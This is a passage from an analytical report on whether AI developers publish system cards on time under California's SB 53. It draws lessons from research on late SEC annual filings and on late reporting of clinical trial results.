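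xAI's record is the most suggestive evidence that the law had an effect. Its lag fell from at least 34 days for Grok 4 to six for Grok 4.5, and perhaps to zero for Grok 4.6. It was also releasing models faster, with Grok 4.7 following in September, as reported by Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*. Shorter delays at a faster pace are hard to reconcile with the idea that a heavy workload causes lateness. They fit legal pressure well, but SpaceX had also listed its shares in June, and a listed company has other reasons to keep its paperwork in order.

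Even with this improvement, xAI has no card that outsiders can confirm was on time. Adding Grok 4.5 brings its known record to 0 of 2 on time, and the Wilson interval still runs from 0% to 66%.

### Restricted releases and the start of the clock

Google showed its model Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September 2026 and published a safety report 13 days later, on 13 October. Whether the report was late depends on what counts as release. If release means the first day any member of the public could use the model, showing it to partners doesn't count. Under SB 53, the answer depends on what the partners could do with the model. If Google let them use it for their own work, it had deployed the model and had to publish a transparency report on 30 September. If Google only demonstrated the model or gave them access mainly to evaluate it, it didn't have to publish one yet. It is unclear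 what access the partners had, or whether Google published something shorter then.

Anthropic published a full card for the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, which avoided the question. Google could fairly reply that Argon's report also came within two weeks.

There is a good argument for counting the publication deadline from the day partners get access. A restricted model can still harm people who have no access to it, for example if somebody steals a partner's login or if a partner uses the model to make decisions about its customers. Unlike the partners, those people can't ask the developer for its test results. A company could also keep widening a restricted release until thousands of people were using an undocumented model.

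But starting that early has drawbacks. A small first release gives a developer the chance to find problems before millions of people are exposed to them. If every such trial required a finished report, some companies would skip the trial and go straight to a public launch. Those that still ran trials would have to reveal confidential work with partners. Outsiders could also seldom tell whether the rule applied, because the purpose of a partner's access is usually stated in a contract they can't read.

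The date of first public access therefore remains the more practical starting point for judging punctuality, but the date of the first restricted release is also worth recording. Argon would then have a recorded gap of 13 days but not count as late, and a company that kept a widely used model undocumented for half a year would stand out.

### When punctuality becomes compliance

Before 2026, a developer that published its system cards on time did so by choice, even if customers and critics expected it, whereas a large developer that does so now may only be obeying the law. Anthropic had asked for such a rule, so its punctual cards in 2026 add little to what its earlier ones showed about its safety culture.

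Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the law careful developers published 95% of their cards on time and careless ones 50%. An on-time card was then 1.9 times as likely from a careful developer as from a careless one (95 ÷ 50), and a late card was 10 times as likely from a careless one (50 ÷ 5). If the law raises these rates to 99% and 95%, an on-time card is only 1.04 times as likely from a careful developer (99 ÷ 95), so it carries almost no information. A late card is still 5 times as likely from a careless developer (5 ÷ 1).

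A late system card can therefore still be a useful warning, even though publishing on time is no longer reassuring. What it warns of has changed slightly. A company that publishes late in 2026 may be careless about its legal duties, or its lawyers may have concluded that the duty didn't apply to that model, as Google could say of the Deep Think upgrade. The company's explanation matters more than it did when no law applied, and a reporter who notices a missing card can now ask whether the company thinks the law covers the model.

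Ranking developers by how often they publish system cards on time becomes nearly useless under these conditions. An observer would need about 280 releases from each of two developers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between on-time rates of 99% and 95%. GovAI's list averages 94 models per developer over eight years.

The remaining differences will be in what the cards contain. A company that used to publish a thorough card three weeks late can now publish a thin one on release day and add the detailed results later. This would look like an improvement to anyone tracking only first publication dates, but readers would wait just as long for the results. For models released under SB 53, the date when detailed results on dangerous capabilities appeared therefore deserves more attention than the date the card came out.

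## What late reporting has revealed in finance and clinical trials

Among the 2025 and 2026 releases whose outcome outsiders could establish, only six had late or missing system cards, too few to show what lateness reveals about a developer. Researchers have far more data on finance and clinical trials, where reports have legal deadlines. In finance, they have compared thousands of late annual reports with punctual ones and followed what happened to the companies. Research on clinical trials covers consequences less, but it shows that an observer could easily mistake a well-staffed organisation for a conscientious one.

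### Late annual reports

Companies listed in the United States must file an annual report with the stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The deadline used to be 90 days after the end of their financial year. From December 2003 the SEC shortened it to 75 days for companies whose publicly held shares were worth at least $75 million, and from December 2006 to 60 days for those above $700 million.

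A company that can't meet the deadline must file a notice within one business day of missing it, explaining why and stating whether it expects to file soon. The notice automatically gives it another 15 days to file and still count as on time. If it takes longer, it loses access to a quick procedure for selling new shares for at least a year, and its exchange may eventually delist its shares. Missing a deadline can also break the terms of a company's loans, according to *Late SEC Filings Guide* (Smith and Lee, 2025).

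*Extension and violations of the statutory SEC form 10-K filing requirements* (Alford, Jones and Zmijewski, 1992 working paper, final version 1994) was an early study of these delays. It covered reports from 1978 to 1985. About 20% were late, and most of the companies that filed late were in financial distress, according to the summary in *SEC Filings, Regulatory Deadlines, and Capital Market Consequences* (Bartov and Konchitchki, 2017).

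That 20% may be too high. Bartov and Konchitchki compared 100 filing dates in a widely used commercial database with the SEC's own records and found the database unreliable. Many companies that it listed as late without a notice had filed on time, and the earlier study may have included similar errors. In *Did Accelerated Filing Requirements and SOX Section 404 Affect the Timeliness...*, Impink, Lubberink and colleagues (2012) first classified 4,217 reports as late, but found by hand-checking that 798 of those had a later deadline than they had assumed. The remaining 3,419 made up 9% of their sample of 38,414 reports. Counts of late system cards will probably contain more errors than these, because system cards have no central public archive.

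Bartov and Konchitchki studied 2,115 companies that filed a late notice for the first time between 2000 and 2009. Shares fell by an average of 2.0% around the notice of a late annual report, after allowing for movements in the wider market. The fall was larger, at 2.9%, for late quarterly reports, which are shorter and unaudited. A company that can't finish the easier report on time probably has a more serious problem.

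Over the next nine months or so, the shares in the whole sample lost about another 13%. Within two years, 16.2% of the companies had stopped trading on their exchange for reasons other than a merger, compared with 6.9% of companies in general.

The second comparison probably exaggerates how much lateness reveals beyond other information, because late companies tend to be small and already struggling. In Impink and colleagues' sample, 63% of the late companies had made a loss that year, compared with 29% of the punctual ones. An investor who followed such a company would have expected trouble even without the notice. But the shares kept falling for months, which wouldn't have happened if investors had known everything the delay implied. The companies also went on making losses over the next two quarters, so investors weren't simply punishing them for breaking a rule.

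Early filing is informative too. Brooks, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that companies that filed their annual reports early tended to have better earnings and higher share returns in later years (*The timeliness of 10-K filings, financial performance, and stock returns*).

### Capacity and priorities

An organisation may report late because it lacks the staff, expertise or systems to finish on time, or because it puts other work first. In the long run, capacity and priorities are hard to separate, since an organisation decides how many people to hire. But only priorities are part of safety culture, and a company that lacks capacity needs a different remedy from one that gives reporting low priority.

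US law shortened the reporting deadline twice, which let Impink and colleagues test whether limited capacity makes companies late. If most companies were already working at their limit, a deadline 15 days earlier should have made more of them late, but the share of late reports fell slightly in the year of the first cut, from 8% to 7%. The second cut seemed to increase lateness among the largest companies, but the effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for companies that the Wall Street Journal had linked to a scandal over backdated stock options.

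The law also gave companies more work. From November 2004, companies with at least $75 million of publicly held shares had to report on their internal controls, the checks that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, and have an auditor give an opinion on them. A serious flaw in these controls is called a material weakness.

| Financial year | Late, all companies above $75 million | Late, no material weakness | Late, material weakness |
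|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 4% | no reports yet | no reports yet |
| 2004 | 13% | 6% | 52% |
| 2005 | 9% | 4% | 52% |
| 2006 | 7% | 4% | 48% |

Lateness more than tripled in the first year of the new duty, but companies with weak controls accounted for the increase. Lateness did not rise significantly among the rest, which suggests that the increase was not simply an effect of workload.

Weak controls may not have caused all these delays, because an auditor who discovers a weakness needs time for extra checks. Either way, the delay was a useful warning to outsiders, because the late notice came out before the annual report that disclosed the weakness. Among companies that had to report on their controls, 63% of those that filed late had a material weakness, compared with 7% of those that filed on time. Still, nearly half of the companies with a weakness filed on time, so punctuality was less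 reassuring than those figures suggest.

Other evidence suggests that late filing depends a good deal on a company's capacity. According to Audit Analytics' *Late Filings* (2016), the largest companies made up about 25% of annual report filers between 2000 and 2015 but sent only 2% of the late notices. Other companies were therefore roughly 16 times as likely to send one. Brooks and colleagues cite a survey of retired audit partners, who said that companies able to report early had more experienced accountants, better computer systems and stronger controls. CFO Brew's *Late 10-K filings increased last year* (2024) reports that Tupperware and other companies blamed their delays on a lack of accounting staff. That explanation can be true and still not excuse a company, which may have chosen not to pay for enough accountants.

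Most AI developers with late cards are large or belong to large companies, but a large company may still have a small team testing its models.

### Whether the stated reason matters

In Bartov and Konchitchki's sample, companies that blamed accounting problems were 41 days late on average, compared with 13 days for those that blamed events such as staff turnover and 11 days for those whose reason was unclear. But over the 60 trading days after the notice, shares in the companies with accounting problems fell by only a further 1.1%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while shares in those with unclear reasons fell by 8.6%. Companies that admitted to an accounting problem seem to have given investors most of the bad news at once.

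About a fifth of the notices in Impink and colleagues' sample contained no meaningful explanation. Shares in those companies fell by 1.4% within two days, a larger drop than followed any type of stated reason. Investors evidently assumed that a company with an innocent explanation would have given it.

A researcher who studied late reports with Julia Higgs and Feng Chen wrote in Lawyer Monthly that companies asking for an extension were more likely to correct their accounts later or face action by the SEC, even when the stated reason was fairly innocuous. The SEC charged eight companies in April 2021 and five more in August 2023 with leaving the real reason for the delay out of their late-filing notices, according to Goodwin's *Recent SEC’s Enforcement Actions Highlight Continued Focus on Late Filing Disclosures* (2023). WilmerHale's *Recent SEC Enforcement Activity Serves as a Reminder That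 Rule 12b-25 Requires Substantive Disclosures* (2023) reports that all five of the 2023 companies announced corrections to earlier accounts within three weeks of their notices.

A company's promised filing date is easier to check than its reason for being late. In Bartov and Konchitchki's sample, 87% of the companies with late annual reports said they would file within the 15 extra days, and 23% of those did not.

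### Late clinical trial results

A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, within a year after researchers collect the last data on the trial's main question. The requirement applies whether or not a journal publishes the results. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, had no practical way to fine sponsors until a further rule in 2016, according to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*. The first results under that rule were due in January 2018.

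DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, checked every trial whose results were due. Of 4,209 trials, 40.9% had posted results on the registry within the one-year deadline and 63.8% had posted them either on time or late, HealthDay (2020) reported. DeVito and colleagues called compliance "poor, and not improving" and thought the likely reason was that regulators weren't enforcing the law.

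Cardiac Interventions Today's *Study Shows More Than Half of United States Clinical Trials Fail to Comply With Law on Reporting Results* (2020) reports that universities, hospitals and governments were far more likely than companies to break the rules, and that trials sponsored by the US government, which made the law, were the least likely to have results posted on time. These differences probably reflect who handles the reporting more than how much each sponsor cares about sharing results with the public. A drug company needs the FDA's approval to sell its products, so it has good reason to employ people who deal with the regulator's deadlines. At a university, the job may fall to a researcher who has run only one or two trials.

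A commentary on the study, quoted by the University of Oxford, recommended dedicated staff and a senior "transparency officer" to help researchers report on time. It also proposed that universities consider complete reporting when they evaluate academics. The staff would add capacity and the evaluations would give researchers a reason to prioritize reporting, so the commentary in effect attributes late reporting to both limited capacity and low priority.

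A later study gives some support to the idea that priorities matter. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, published in December 2025, covered 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017. Journals had published articles on 69% of them, but only 46% had summary results in the registry. Researchers build careers on articles, and many evidently made time for an article but not for a registry entry, which is usually no more work. They may also have thought they had no duty to post results, since a federal court established only in February 2020 that the law covered trials from before 2017.

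Reporting can also be very slow outside the United States. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that the universities posted results an average of 981 days after a trial ended. They had 1,468 overdue trials in October 2020 by the study's standard. Tracking data listed only four of these as breaches of US law, which is probably far too few because the data did not yet cover the older trials that the February 2020 ruling had brought under the law. Some of the missing results may have been available elsewhere, so the figures don't prove that British universities were more secretive than American ones.

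The differences between sponsors therefore reflect their values less than their staffing and what they stand to lose. An AI developer could likewise publish its system cards on time because it has a good compliance department, even if its engineers ignore warnings about a model.

### How far this applies to system cards

Lateness is informative in finance because the deadlines are fixed, the samples are large, and outsiders observe what happens next. System cards now partly meet the first condition, since California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety information by the day of deployment. In one respect a late card is more revealing than a late annual report, because an AI developer that is short of staff can postpone the release, while a company can't postpone the end of its financial year.

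The small number of releases may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Suppose careless AI developers were late about half the time, like companies with weak accounting controls, and careful ones about 5% of the time. If releases were independent of each other, about 15 releases from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. However, nobody knows which developers belong in which group. Impink and colleagues could rely on auditors' judgements of which companies had weak controls, but no auditor publishes a comparable judgement on every AI developer.

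Corrections to system cards could serve as a substitute, as corrected accounts do in finance. A researcher could test whether late cards need more corrections than punctual ones. Counting change log entries would be unfair to Anthropic and OpenAI, which list their corrections, while xAI revised its Grok 4.5 card without listing the changes. The researcher would have to compare saved copies of each card. Better still, outside testers could repeat a sample of the reported tests on the released models.

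To judge whether a developer lacked the capacity to report safety results or gave them low priority, an observer can look at what it finished by release day. A developer that publishes benchmark scores but no safety results, as most companies in the 2025 transparency index did, resembles the university researchers who wrote articles but left the registry empty. Lack of capacity is also a better excuse for a late 300-page card than for omitting half a page of basic facts, just as a late quarterly report is more worrying than a late annual one.

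Changes in a developer's punctuality can help explain why its cards were late, if outsiders know what caused the changes. If a developer becomes punctual after hiring more people to write its cards, without new outside pressure, it probably lacked capacity before. A developer that becomes punctual after public criticism, with the same staff, could probably have been punctual all along. Google's improvement in 2025 followed criticism and new laws, which suggests a change in priorities, but it may also have assigned more people to the work.

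Developers could make late cards easier to judge by publishing a short notice whenever one is delayed, giving the reason and an expected date. OpenAI did something close to this for Deep Research and did what it had promised, whereas Google gave no date for its Gemini 2.5 Pro report, so nobody could check whether it was on schedule. A notice would take almost no effort, and a record of missed dates would soon become useful evidence. The stated reasons would deserve less trust, at least until a regulator checked them, as the SEC does for late financial filings.
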